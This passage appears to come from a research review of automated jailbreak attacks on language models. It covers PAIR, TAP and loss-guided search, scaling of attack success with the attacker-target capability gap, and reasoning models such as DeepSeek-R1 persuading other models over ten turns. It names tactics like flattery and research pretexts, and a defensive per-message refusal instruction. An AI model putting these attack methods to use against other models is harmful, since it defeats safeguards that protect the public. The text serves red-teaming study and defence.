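Some of the gain could come from the extra computation, though extra rounds alone seem to do little. When Sabbaghi and colleagues ran PAIR for 15 rounds instead of three, with Mixtral attacking Llama-2-7B, it found only two more jailbreaks after the third round, 11% of its total. Their own method found 37% of its jailbreaks after the third round. They observed that PAIR's attacker tends to drift away from the original request after a few refusals, a problem TAP's off-topic check is meant to limit.

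With Mixtral as the attacker, the method also beat TAP by 12 to 30 points on three of four other open-weight targets. Both methods succeeded every time on the fourth.

### DeepSeek-R1 as an unguided attacker

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is an open-weight model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. If PAIR's attackers lacked reasoning, R1 should have done much better than Mixtral. Sabbaghi and colleagues used it as PAIR's attacker against two closed models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview.

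Their own method could not calculate a loss for these closed targets, so it ran the search against open-weight models instead and then sent every prompt from that search to the closed target. The attacker never read the closed target's answers, so the attack was static for that target. The table gives success rates on 50 requests, with Mixtral as the attacker except where the table names R1.

| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview |
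|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 20% | 16% |
| PAIR with DeepSeek-R1 | 16% | 16% |
| TAP | 28% | 20% |
| Adversarial Reasoning, loss from Llama-2-7B | 10% | 6% |
| Adversarial Reasoning, loss from Llama-3-8B-RR | 18% | 30% |
| Adversarial Reasoning, loss from R2D2 | 14% | 24% |
| Adversarial Reasoning, mean loss of all three | 36% | 56% |

R1 broke Claude for eight requests, and the ordinary PAIR attacker broke it for ten. Each broke o1-preview for eight. Sabbaghi and colleagues conclude that feedback based on the loss is "necessary to jailbreak stronger models". The figures don't support a claim that strong, because TAP and PAIR both broke each target for some requests without such feedback. Eight successes out of 50 are also compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 29%, so R1 could have been a moderately better attacker without the test showing it. A large improvement is unlikely, at least in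 this program and with these instructions.

Willingness could be a factor again. Sabbaghi and colleagues chose Vicuna and Mixtral because nothing in them would stop them from complying, whereas R1 has had some safety training and may have refused some of its turns as the attacker. That training can't have been very strong, since R1 complied with every request they tried when it was the target. They also cite a study by Kritz and colleagues in which OpenAI's reasoning model o3 underperformed as an attacker, but o3 is a closed model with its refusals in place, so that result is even harder to attribute to reasoning. PAIR may also suit R1 poorly, because the target sees each prompt without any history. R1 was an effective attacker in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, where it could hold a conversation with the target.

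### Better reasoning or better feedback

Together, the two studies suggest that written reasoning by the attacker matters less than the quality of the feedback it receives. PAIR did only slightly worse when Mixtral no longer wrote an assessment, and replacing Mixtral with a reasoning model brought no measurable improvement. Better feedback more than tripled Vicuna's success rate on Llama-3-8B.

The comparison of stand-ins is the best evidence for the second half of that claim, because only the source of the loss changes while the attacker and the search stay the same. On o1-preview, success ranged from 6% with Llama-2-7B as the stand-in to 56% with the mean loss of all three. Noise explains only a few points of that gap. Sending only the best prompt from the Llama-2-7B search worked for 10% of requests, compared with 6% for sending them all, and the researchers could not stop o1-preview's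 answers from varying between tries. On GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, however, the best single stand-in did slightly better than the mean. On Cygnet, a model with a strict safety filter, the choice of stand-in made almost no difference, because no version of the attack succeeded for more than 2% of requests.

In another test, Sabbaghi and colleagues took ten requests on which Mixtral had succeeded after more than one round and gave it the prompts in the wrong order when it acted as critic. It succeeded on five of the ten with the order reversed and on four with the order shuffled. The drop somewhat exaggerates the effect, because all ten requests had already worked once and a repeat with the correct order might also have missed a few. Still, Mixtral did the same amount of reasoning in each case, and the misleading order made that reasoning much less useful.

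One of TAP's results seems to contradict this, since the search did just as well when GPT-4 scored answers on a two-point scale instead of a ten-point one. This is probably because GPT-4 graded the text of the answers, and most refusals read alike. The loss is computed from the target's probabilities, which can differ widely between two prompts that both end in a refusal. The attacker benefits from information it could not get by reading the answer, and a finer scale alone does not supply that.

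The answer also depends on what counts as reasoning. In a summary for lay readers, Sabbaghi and colleagues credit their results to treating the attack as a reasoning problem instead of trial and error. By reasoning they mean the whole loop of comparing, rewriting and backtracking, most of which the program organises. *AutoDAN-Reasoning* (2025), a later attack paper, likewise describes their method as a way of using more computation during the attack, and groups it with a method that just samples many prompts and keeps the best. Reasoning in this wider sense clearly helped, but a 13-billion-parameter model could do its part of the loop because each of its own steps was small.

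These results don't show that a capable attacker is unnecessary. Mixtral beat Vicuna with every method on Llama-3-8B, by up to 58 points, and the two models differ in knowledge and fluency as well as reasoning. The two studies tried only four attackers in total, and developers have since replaced all the closed targets. Sabbaghi and colleagues gave the loss signal to Vicuna and Mixtral but report no run in which R1 had it, which would be the most informative test. If R1 did no better than Mixtral with the same signal, the case against needing reasoning would be much stronger. If R1 did far better, that would mean PAIR's feedback was too poor for its reasoning to help.

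## Six hundred attacker and target pairs: success as a function of the capability gap

The first experiments with tree search and related methods compared at most three attackers each, too few to show how success changes with the attacker's ability. Panfilov and colleagues ran 22 attackers against 29 targets, more than 600 pairs, and looked for a rule to predict, from two models' benchmark scores, how often one will jailbreak the other. They first published the study in May 2025 as *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, with two attacks and 27 models. A February 2026 revision added more targets and two more attacks, including TAP, and changed "Laws" in the title to "Trends".

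### Twenty-two attackers without refusals

The attackers came from five open-weight families: Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Their MMLU-Pro scores ranged from 0.15 for Qwen-2.5-0.5B to about 0.62. (A caption in the paper lists Llama-3.2-1B as the least capable model, but that model's listed score is 0.19.) Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten answer choices, so the weakest attackers scored only slightly better than the roughly 0.10 expected from guessing.

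Panfilov and colleagues removed the attacker models' refusals to avoid mistaking unwillingness for inability. To check that this had worked, they sent harmful requests directly to the altered models and counted how many the models answered. But a model that answers such requests might still be reluctant to write prompts that manipulate another model. Any remaining reluctance would make the models with the most safety training look like worse attackers than they are.

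The targets kept their safety training. They included unaltered versions of the open-weight models and several closed models from Google and OpenAI, such as OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Every target also received Meta's system prompt for Llama 2, which tells a model to answer safely. With that prompt, the targets seldom complied with harmful requests sent directly, so most of the successes were due to the attackers.

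In each pair, the attacker ran four attacks on the target, using the first 50 requests in *HarmBench*. Two of them, PAIR and TAP, revise single prompts. A third, Crescendo, starts with harmless conversation and approaches the request over several turns. The attacker model also served as the judge during the attack, so GPT-4 had no part in the search, unlike in the original TAP experiments. Afterwards, the separate *HarmBench* judge scored every answer from the target.

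An attack could make up to 25 attempts at each request and needed only one success, so an attacker can do well on this measure even if most of its prompts fail. If attempts were independent, a 2.7% chance of success on each would be enough to succeed on about half of the requests, because 1 − 0.973²⁵ is about 0.5. Real attempts aren't independent, since some requests are harder than others and the attacker learns from its failures. But the calculation shows why the ability an attacker needs depends on the query budget, which is about 25 for every figure in the study.

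### Average success rises almost in a straight line

Panfilov and colleagues first averaged each attacker's success over all the targets. This average rises almost linearly with the attacker's MMLU-Pro score. The revised paper gives the Spearman rank correlation, which equals 1 when attackers rank in the same order by score and by success, as above 0.88 in one place and above 0.84 in another. The first version has 0.84 in both places, so the lower figure in the revision is probably left over from it. Either figure means that more capable attackers were usually more successful.

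Average success can rise in a straight line even if success against each target follows an S-shaped curve. A slight improvement in the attacker makes little difference against targets it already breaks almost every time or almost never, and the most difference against those in between. The 29 targets range from easy to very hard, so some are always in the middle of their curves as the attacker improves, and the average keeps rising at much the same rate.

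More capable targets were harder to break. For each target, Panfilov and colleagues took the highest success rate any attacker achieved with any attack. This rate fell gradually as the target's score approached 0.62, the score of the strongest attacker, and then dropped quickly. In the first version, an S-shaped curve accounted for 80% of the variation between targets (R² = 0.80) after the researchers excluded the early Llama models.

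They suggest that capable models are better at following safety guidelines and at working out what a user really intends. However, the most capable targets were also closed models whose developers had put a lot of work into safety training. Because capability and safety training increased together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop is due to each.

### The curve for a typical target

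Benchmark scores and success rates both lie between 0 and 1, which makes straight lines awkward, since a line eventually predicts a rate above 100% or below zero. Panfilov and colleagues therefore converted both with the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A score of 0.5 has a logit of 0, higher scores have positive logits and lower ones negative. The capability gap is the difference between the two models' logits:

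gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

The capability gap is 0 when the attacker and target have the same score and negative when the attacker is weaker. For each target, the researchers took each attacker's best attack and fitted a straight line to the logit of success against the gap. Converted back to percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve.

For the median target, leaving out the early Llama models, the revised paper gives a slope k of 1.73 and a second parameter b of −0.79. It would be natural to read b as the intercept, the value of the line where the gap is 0. An attacker as capable as its target would then succeed on only 31% of requests. But the lines for individual targets, apart from four early Llama models, mostly have positive intercepts, with a median of about 1.2, which corresponds to 77%. The figures only agree if b is the gap at which success reaches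 50%. The curve is then

logit(success) = 1.73 × (gap + 0.79).

A target that scores 0.62, the same as the strongest attacker in the study, has a logit of ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49. An attacker that also scores 0.62 has a gap of 0, so the logit of success is 1.73 × 0.79 = 1.37, and the predicted rate is about 80%. An attacker that scores 0.40 has a logit of −0.41 and a gap of −0.90. The logit of success is then 1.73 × (−0.90 + 0.79), or about −0.18, so this clearly weaker attacker would still break a typical target of this kind for about 45% of requests.

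Running the calculation in the other direction gives the attacker score needed for a chosen success rate.

| Target's score | For 10% success | For 50% success | For 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.87 |

These numbers are calculated from the fitted curve, not measured. No attacker in the study scored above 0.62, so three of the nine (0.64, 0.73 and 0.87) lie outside the tested range. A model would score above 0.08 by guessing, so any attacker should reach 10% against a typical target at 0.40.

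Against the target that scores 0.62, an attacker needs a score of 0.17 to succeed 10% of the time and 0.73 to succeed 90% of the time. The weakest models in the study score about 0.17, and the strongest scores below 0.73. Changing the target shifts the required score nearly as much. For a 50% success rate, an attacker needs 0.23 against a target that scores 0.40 and 0.64 against one that scores 0.80.

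A slope of 1.73 means that if the attacker's odds of answering an exam question correctly double while the target's stay the same, the odds of a jailbreak rise by a factor of 2^1.73, or about 3.3. This factor is the same everywhere on the curve, but the change in percentage points is largest in the middle.

### Whether the gap is the right measure

For any one target, the capability gap predicts success no better than the attacker's own score. The target's logit is constant, so subtracting it shifts all 22 attackers sideways by the same amount and doesn't change how well the curve fits. The gap is useful only if it aligns the curves for different targets, so that a curve fitted to one set of targets can predict results for another.

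The curves line up fairly well for targets from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and Vicuna families. The curves for most Llama 3 models have a similar shape but lie further to the right, so an attacker needs a larger capability advantage to reach the same success rate. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to stronger safeguards. The gap in general ability therefore explains only part of the difference between targets, and how thoroughly the developer trained a model to refuse explains some of the rest.

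The researchers used the curve for the Qwen2.5 targets to predict success against the closed reasoning models, which they had not used to fit it. The predictions came close to the measured rates. This is the most useful evidence that the capability gap predicts success, because every closed target outscored every attacker, which is the case that matters most for security. But the Qwen2.5 curve fitted new targets best of several family curves. Someone choosing a curve before seeing the results could have chosen Llama 3's and predicted much lower success.

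Panfilov and colleagues also used the median curve to forecast how well human attackers would do against future models. They represented a human expert by an assumed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898. With the revised parameters, such a person would still succeed on about half of the requests against a model that scores 0.95, and on fewer against models that score higher. This forecast is much less reliable than the rest of the study. It treats a skilled human attacker as equivalent to a language model with a certain exam score, and it relies on scores near the top of the scale. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 widens the gap by about as much as going from 0.50 to 0.68, so a handful of faulty test questions could change the result.

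### What holds for TAP alone

The headline curve uses whichever of the four attacks did best for each pair. TAP was the most effective attack overall, but its own success rates can only be equal to or lower than the rates used for the curve.

Part of the difference is luck. With 50 requests, the measured success rate of an attack that works half the time has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If four equally good attacks had independent errors, the highest measured rate would be about 7 points too high on average. The real effect is probably smaller, since all the attacks were tested on the same 50 requests and TAP was often the best for reasons other than luck.

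The other attacks may also have worked better than TAP against particular targets. In the first version, which compared only PAIR and Crescendo, Panfilov and colleagues found that Crescendo did worse than PAIR overall with the same number of prompts, but better against the more robust targets. If Crescendo also beat TAP against those targets, the curve exaggerates TAP's success most for them.

The size of the tree works in the opposite direction. In this study, TAP sent 25 prompts, 7 in the first round and 6 in each of the next three, and kept only two from one round to the next. Weak attackers might do better with the original settings, which allowed up to 340 prompts and kept ten, and the score needed for a given success rate would then be lower. The study doesn't test this.

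In the first version, the separate curves for PAIR and Crescendo had almost the same slope, and the curve for the more effective attack lay further to the left. If that also holds for TAP, a better program and a more capable attacker are partly interchangeable. For example, if a better program moved the median curve 0.3 to the left (an invented figure), the score an attacker needs for 50% success against a target at 0.62 would fall from 0.43 to 0.35. Panfilov and colleagues similarly attribute the success that Crescendo's inventors reported to their use of GPT-4 as the attacker, whose capability made up for a less effective method.

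### The judge chooses prompts but does not improve them

Because each attacker was also its own judge, a weak attacker had a weak judge. To separate the two effects, Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two fixed attackers, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B, and changed only the judge. More capable judges agreed more closely with the *HarmBench* judge. The choice of judge made almost no difference to how often at least one of the 25 prompts worked, but the prompt that the judge ranked highest succeeded more often when the judge was more capable.

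A better judge therefore picked better prompts from the set but didn't lead the attacker to write better ones. This is perhaps surprising, since PAIR's attacker reads the judge's score before each revision. But the attacker can also read the target's answer, and when that answer is a refusal, the score adds little information.

Panfilov and colleagues conclude that attackers don't need an expensive closed model as judge during the search, because they can sort the answers afterwards. A good judge would still help an attacker who has only one chance to use a prompt, perhaps because the target's owner closes accounts after a few suspicious messages.

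The result may not carry over to TAP. PAIR uses the judge's score only as feedback, but TAP also uses it to choose which two prompts to keep for the next round, so a judge that ranks badly could cause TAP to discard the most promising branches. Some of TAP's improvement with more capable attackers could therefore come from better judging. Running the same test inside TAP, with one attacker and several judges, would show how much.

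### Which abilities go with successful attacks

Panfilov and colleagues tested two other benchmarks as predictors of attack success: GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, and IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Neither correlated with success as strongly as the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro.

This bears on how much reasoning a tree-search attacker needs. Many of the mathematics and physics questions in MMLU-Pro take several steps of calculation, as do the problems in GSM8K. If a lack of step-by-step deduction had been the main limit on the attackers, those scores should have predicted success best. The social-science questions depend more on careful reading and knowledge of people and institutions, which fits the researchers' guess that good attackers are persuasive.

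But the evidence for that guess is thin. Models that do well on one part of the test do well on the others, so the correlations are all high and fairly close together. With only 22 attackers, a measured correlation of 0.9 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.77 to 0.96, although comparing two correlations for the same models is somewhat more precise than this range suggests. The attackers also aren't independent, since they come from five families, and models in a family share much of their training data and method. An easy test can also predict success poorly just because the better models all get nearly full marks, whatever ability it measures.

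The correlation with general capability has a similar weakness. The higher-scoring attackers are mostly larger and newer, so they differ from the others in many ways besides reasoning. None of the five families consists of reasoning models like DeepSeek-R1, so the study also cannot show what reasoning training adds.

A small model trained specifically to write jailbreaks might also be a far more effective attacker than its MMLU-Pro score implies, as Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge, and their curve would not predict this.

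### The early Llama models

The curve does not fit the Llama 2 models or Llama-3-8B. Their MMLU-Pro scores are low among the models in the study, so the curve predicts that the stronger attackers should break them almost every time. Yet the Llama 2 models remained exceptionally hard to break, even for far more capable attackers. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that MMLU-Pro is a poor measure of how well these models resist attacks, and they exclude the models from the general trend. They also mention evidence that Meta trained Llama 3 on examples of attacks, which may explain its resistance.

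Excluding the targets that didn't fit the curve is reasonable, since they clearly behave differently, but the researchers decided to do so after seeing the results, so the close fit for the remaining targets partly reflects that choice. A new model could behave like Qwen2.5, as a forecast from the median curve assumes, or like Llama 2, and its benchmark score would not show which.

The exceptions mean that an attacker more capable than its target may still fail. When Vicuna-13B failed against Llama-2-7B in the first TAP experiments, it was unclear whether a better attacker would have succeeded. The new results make it less likely that a moderately better attacker would have succeeded, at least with 25 prompts.

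Llama-3-8B lies off the general trend, but the attacker's ability still mattered a great deal against it. In tests by Sabbaghi and colleagues, TAP succeeded far more often against this model when Mixtral replaced Vicuna as the attacker. A model can resist weak attackers better than its score predicts and still be jailbroken by stronger ones.

(The choice of system prompt may have made the exceptions look somewhat larger. All the targets received the prompt written for Llama 2, which presumably suited Llama 2 best. It can hardly explain the whole difference, because these models had already been unusually hard to break in earlier studies.)

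### Room for a floor or a jump

A floor, a level below which attackers fail against every target, would be easiest to find among the smallest attackers, such as Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. Panfilov and colleagues describe a nearly straight rise in average success with MMLU-Pro score, with no initial stretch of failure. For an attacker that scores 0.15, the median curve predicts 28% success against a target that scores 0.40, 8% against one at 0.62 and 2% against one at 0.80.

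But the curve would predict some success for these attackers even if there were a floor, because the logit formula never gives exactly zero. A measured rate of zero has no logit, so anyone who fits such a line has to replace the zeros with small positive numbers or leave them out. The predicted 28% therefore follows from the formula and from how the other attackers performed, and only the measured rates for the smallest models could confirm it.

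Measured rates near zero are also hard to interpret. An attacker with a true success rate of 2% will fail on all 50 requests more than a third of the time. In the first version, success never exceeded 20% where the gap was below −3.5, roughly the gap between an attacker at 0.15 and a target at 0.85. The median curve predicts 1% or 2% there. The 20% limit is compatible with that prediction, but also with no success or with much more than predicted.

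The case against a jump is better, though incomplete. On the median curve for a target at 0.62, success climbs from 25% to 75% as the attacker's score rises from 0.28 to 0.58, which is most of the tested range. The 22 attackers' scores were about 0.02 apart on average. If success against a typical target jumped from almost never to almost always at a particular score, the points for attackers on both sides of that score would lie far from a gentle curve, and the fit would be poor.

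A smaller jump could easily go unnoticed. Each measured rate comes from 50 requests, so a true rate of 50% could be measured as anything from about 36% to 64%. MMLU-Pro is also an imprecise measure of attacking skill. If success jumps at a certain level of skill, but models with the same score differ considerably in skill, then attackers with similar scores could fall on either side of that level, and a smooth curve through their results would hide the jump.

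Single requests could have sharp thresholds too. An attacker might need one level of ability to get a target to write an insulting message and a higher one to get it to write working malware, with no partial success in between. If the thresholds for the 50 requests are spread out, the share that an attacker can be expected to break still rises smoothly with its ability. To find out whether a particular request has a threshold, an experimenter would have to run it many times with attackers at closely spaced ability levels and report its results separately.

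## Reasoning models attacking without a search program

None of Panfilov and colleagues' 22 attackers was a reasoning model, and a program organised the attack in every experiment described so far. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Thilo Hagendorff, Erik Derner and Nuria Oliver gave four reasoning models the same written instructions and let each one try to talk other models into answering harmful requests, with no program organising the attack. They released a preprint in August 2025. *Nature Communications* published the study in February 2026 with the same main results and an important new test, using an attacker that isn't a reasoning model.

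### Ten turns with each target

Two of the attackers are open-weight (DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B) and two are closed (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok 3 Mini). Each attacker held a ten-turn conversation with all nine targets about each of 70 requests, for a total of 2,520 conversations and 25,200 messages to the targets. The requests covered seven areas, including cybercrime, poison and self-harm.

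The attacker's system prompt stated the request, suggested several kinds of persuasion, and explained how to handle refusals and lead up to the request gradually. The attacker could reason in a private scratchpad before every message, and the target saw everything in the conversation except the scratchpad. No judge scored the answers during the conversation, so the attacker had to judge its own progress. It also couldn't go back and try a different message, so a clumsy one stayed in the conversation and could make the target more likely to refuse in later turns.

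Afterwards, three models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) scored every answer from 0 to 5, where 5 meant guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow. The researchers also scored 100 answers themselves, and their average scores closely matched those of the three models, with an intraclass correlation of 0.925 (1 is perfect agreement). But the models agreed only moderately with each other on the exact score, and the main results count only answers with a 5. On one set of outputs, a more lenient scale from another study raised the share of top scores from 3.1% to 5.7%.

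### What the 97% counts

Hagendorff and colleagues report an overall success rate of 97%, which is the share of the 70 requests for which at least one attacker got an answer scoring 5 from at least one target at some point in the conversation. For each attacker, the table gives the share of requests for which any of the nine targets gave such an answer. The last column gives the share of the attacker's 6,300 messages that the targets refused.

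| Attacker | Requests with a top score | Mean score, all answers | Messages refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 1.85 | 20% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | 2.19 | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 1.70 | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 0.55 | 32% |

The first two attackers differ by two requests, well within the margin of error, and Grok 3 Mini did better on the mean score. Qwen3 235B is clearly behind on every measure.

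The 97% is the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of 36 conversations, not the success rate of any one attacker against any one target. If the conversations were independent and each had a 9.4% chance of success, at least one would succeed 97% of the time, because 1 − 0.906³⁶ ≈ 0.97. Real conversations aren't independent, and some attacker-target pairs did much better than 9.4%, but the overall figure could still be 97% if a typical conversation failed nine times out of ten.

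The targets differed widely when results are pooled across attackers. At least one attacker got a 5 from Claude 4 Sonnet for 2.9% of the requests (two out of 70), compared with 33% for Llama 3.1 70B, 34% for o4-mini, 61% for GPT-4o and 90% for DeepSeek-V3. All five targets date from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

A pair's success rate cannot be higher than the pooled figure for its attacker or for its target. DeepSeek-R1 therefore succeeded against Claude 4 Sonnet for at most two requests. For DeepSeek-V3, the easiest target, the highest rate can only be narrowed to between 26% and 90%. Attacks succeeded against it for 63 requests, and Qwen3 235B succeeded for only nine requests in total, so the other three attackers must account for at least 54 of the 63, and the best of them for at least 18.

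For each pair of attacker and target, the preprint averages the highest score in each conversation, and these averages suggest that many pairs did well. It reports that the three stronger attackers often averaged above 4.5 against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, while Qwen3 235B rarely averaged above 2 against any target.

The targets gave few harmful answers when Hagendorff and colleagues sent them the requests directly. The average score was below 0.5, and even DeepSeek-V3 scored 5 on only three requests. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the attackers' contribution, because each target answered each request once when asked directly but 40 times across the four attackers. If each answer had an independent 4.3% chance of scoring 5, 40 answers would include at least one 5 for 83% of requests. The mean score doesn't depend on the number of tries, though, and it was about four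 times as high with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker as with direct requests.

Refusing direct requests and withstanding persuasion also seem to be partly separate abilities. Claude 4 Sonnet had the third-highest average score on direct requests but was by far the hardest target to jailbreak in conversation.

### An attacker without reasoning training

The preprint didn't test a non-reasoning attacker, so it couldn't show whether reasoning was responsible for the results. For the journal version, Hagendorff and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 the same system prompt and a random subset of the requests. They chose it because its weak safety training made it unlikely to refuse the role. The targets gave 900 answers, which corresponds to ten requests. Four scored 5, and the mean score was 0.89, less than half of DeepSeek-R1's. The researchers conclude that advanced reasoning is "essential" for a high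 success rate.

R1 and V3 are more comparable than most pairs of models because DeepSeek built both on the same base model. The difference between them is also too large to be due to chance, since V3's four top scores can cover at most four of the ten requests, while R1 reached a top score on 90% of its requests.

It is less clear that reasoning ability made the difference. DeepSeek-R1 has a scratchpad and V3 doesn't, so V3 couldn't plan in writing without showing the plan to the target. A program can easily provide a private place to plan. In *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment* (Nathanson, Matuszek and Williams, 2025), a partial replication with shorter conversations, every attacker fills in a record with a plan, a message and a self-criticism, and the target receives only the message. Running DeepSeek-V3 with such a record would show how much of R1's advantage comes from having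 a private place to plan.

DeepSeek-V3 also had a higher mean score than Qwen3 235B, though on far fewer requests. Reasoning training is evidently not sufficient, and the evidence that it is necessary comes from only one non-reasoning attacker.

### How much the instructions planned

Hagendorff and colleagues argue that reasoning models do not need the complex instructions and other scaffolding of earlier attacks. Their tests only partly support this. When they shortened the system prompt to a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attacker seemed unable to succeed. The full prompt supplied a choice of tactics and a general plan, much as the instructions for PAIR and TAP do.

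The researchers also sorted the attackers' messages into ten kinds of persuasion. Flattery or friendliness appeared in 85% of messages, and an educational or research purpose in 69%. Most of what the attackers tried was already in the system prompt, and the researchers saw little additional creativity. (The percentages show how often attackers used a tactic, not whether it worked, since they include all of Qwen3 235B's failures.)

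Nathanson and colleagues tested two system prompts, one that recommends tactics and one that doesn't. The prompt explained about 3% of the variation in how harmful the answers were, while the attacker's model family explained about 9%. This suggests that advice on tactics matters less than Hagendorff and colleagues' results with the shortened prompt imply, at least when the attacker must still write down a plan at every turn.

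### Why Qwen3 235B failed

Qwen3 235B has 18 times as many parameters as Vicuna-13B, the attacker in the first tree-search jailbreak, and can reason at length before it answers. It failed mainly for two reasons that have little to do with its ability to solve hard problems.

It often explained its strategy to the target or listed the questions it was going to ask, although the system prompt forbade this. The target then refused. In many conversations it also acted as if its job were to prevent a jailbreak, and steered the discussion towards safe topics.

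Models lose their roles in ordinary conversations too. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models negotiate hotel bookings, car sales and supply contracts, and counted how often one began to talk like the other party, such as a customer speaking for the hotel. This happened in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting, and typically after seven or more turns. Reasoning helped little, with an average rate of 32.8% for reasoning models and 37.7% for non-reasoning ones, and more reasoning effort made no difference. The open-weight Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models tested, lost its role in only 11.5% of conversations.

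Shekkizhar and colleagues did not test Qwen3, and their models had no harmful task to carry out, so the cause may be different. Still, their results make it less surprising that a large reasoning model can fail where a small one might not. Models playing customers lost their role more often than models playing sellers, and the researchers suggest that training data may favour the seller's side. The attacker's role is even less familiar, because developers train chat models to help whoever is writing to them.

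Safety training could also explain part of the failure. A model trained to refuse harmful tasks might misread an instruction to jailbreak another model as an instruction to protect it. Hagendorff and colleagues used all their attackers as released, so Qwen3 235B's 13% may partly reflect its safety training.

Nathanson and colleagues provide some evidence of how much an attacker's willingness matters. They paired 11 attackers of 0.6 to 120 billion parameters with 11 targets and gave each attacker up to five turns. Attackers that refused more often got much less harmful answers from the targets, with a rank correlation of −0.93. If the harmfulness averages include conversations that ended because the attacker refused, the refusals themselves produce part of this correlation. Size did not reliably predict refusal. Llama-3.1-8B refused 59% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B only 0.3%.

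They also found that harm increased with the ratio of the attacker's size to the target's. The correlation was 0.51, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation in harm between attacker-target pairs. They acknowledge that larger models also differ in training data and safety training, so size itself may not be the cause. One of their three judges was a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

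### DeepSeek-R1 stops after a success

DeepSeek-R1 reached the top score of 5 on more requests than any other attacker, but it usually stopped asking for harmful details once the target had complied. In some conversations it recognised that the jailbreak had worked, cited ethical concerns and withdrew. In others it summarised the target's answers instead of asking more questions. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail, so its mean score was higher even though it reached a 5 on slightly fewer requests.

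Like a tree search, an attacking model can safely stop once the target has given everything the user wants, but stopping sooner can lower its score. Gemini 2.5 Flash often decided it had enough, thanked the target and asked nothing more, and Hagendorff and colleagues believe this typically kept its scores below the maximum. Some of the 19-point gap between Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 may therefore reflect poor judgement about when the task was finished rather than weaker persuasion.

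Longer conversations did not raise the success rate. Every attacker except Grok 3 Mini reached its highest score before the tenth turn, so extra turns would mostly have gone to models that had given up, been found out or moved on to something else.

### What a search program would take over

An attacker in a ten-turn conversation has several jobs that TAP gives to the program or the judge.

| Task | Ten-turn conversation | TAP |
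|---|---|---|
| Plan a sequence of messages | Attacker | Not needed, since each prompt stands alone |
| Keep the strategy out of the message | Attacker | Program sends only the prompt |
| Keep to the request | Attacker | Attacker, with a check by the judge |
| Recover from a bad message | Attacker, in the same conversation | Program can drop the branch, and the target keeps no history |
| Recognise a complete answer | Attacker | Judge |

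Qwen3 235B's failures would probably be less damaging in a tree search. The target would never see a strategy written in the assessment field, and a strategy written in the prompt itself would waste one query instead of spoiling the rest of a conversation. The off-topic check would remove many of the prompts in which the model turned to safe topics. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that requiring structured replies reduced role loss to 9% in their negotiations, which suggests that a fixed format alone can help a model keep its role. Running Qwen3 235B in TAP against the same nine targets would test this.

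DeepSeek-V3's poor result is also weak evidence about tree search, where Vicuna and Mixtral succeeded against many targets without reasoning training. Reasoning may be essential only when a model conducts this kind of conversation without a search program.

Even in a multi-turn attack, a program can have the planning done separately, so the attacker doesn't have to improvise the whole plan during the conversation. Li and colleagues examined ActorAttack, a multi-turn method that uses chains of questions to lead step by step towards the harmful request. Removing the chains substantially lowered success against every target, so planning clearly matters for this attack. Li and colleagues call these "reasoning chains", but they are questions sent to the target, not the attacker's private reasoning.

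Success in conversation doesn't guarantee success in a search program either. Siva Reddy's talk *Jailbreaking Aligned LLMs, Reasoning Models & Agents* (2025) also describes DeepSeek-R1 as very good at writing jailbreaks for other models. But when Sabbaghi and colleagues used R1 in PAIR, it did no better than Mixtral. Different measures of success explain much of this apparent contradiction, since R1's 90% requires only one of nine targets to be jailbroken, while the PAIR results are for one target at a time. Neither experiment showed R1 to be a strong attacker against a Claude model.

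### "Alignment regression"

Hagendorff and colleagues use the term "alignment regression" for a process in which each more capable generation of models weakens the safety of earlier ones, because people can use the new models' reasoning to attack the old ones. In their account, the old models stay the same but become easier to break as attackers improve. The term does not mean that the new models are themselves less safe.

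The idea is plausible and fits the capability-gap curve, on which a better attacker succeeds more often against the same target. But the experiment doesn't follow the process over time. That would take several generations of attackers against one fixed target, and all four reasoning models came out in the first half of 2025. The change from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 is the closest thing to a step between generations, and it made the attacker much more successful. But Qwen3 235B, which is newer than the first release of R1, did far worse.

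Developers can also add protection to old models without retraining them. In another test, Hagendorff and colleagues added a fixed instruction to every message the targets received, telling them to refuse if anything earlier in the conversation had pushed towards harm. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker and ten of the requests, only five of 900 messages produced a top score, and the mean score fell from 1.84 to 0.86. Replacing R1 with V3 lowered the mean by about as much. They did not measure whether the instruction also makes the targets refuse harmless requests, and an attacker that knew about it might find a way around it.

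## Open-weight attackers against frontier models in 2026

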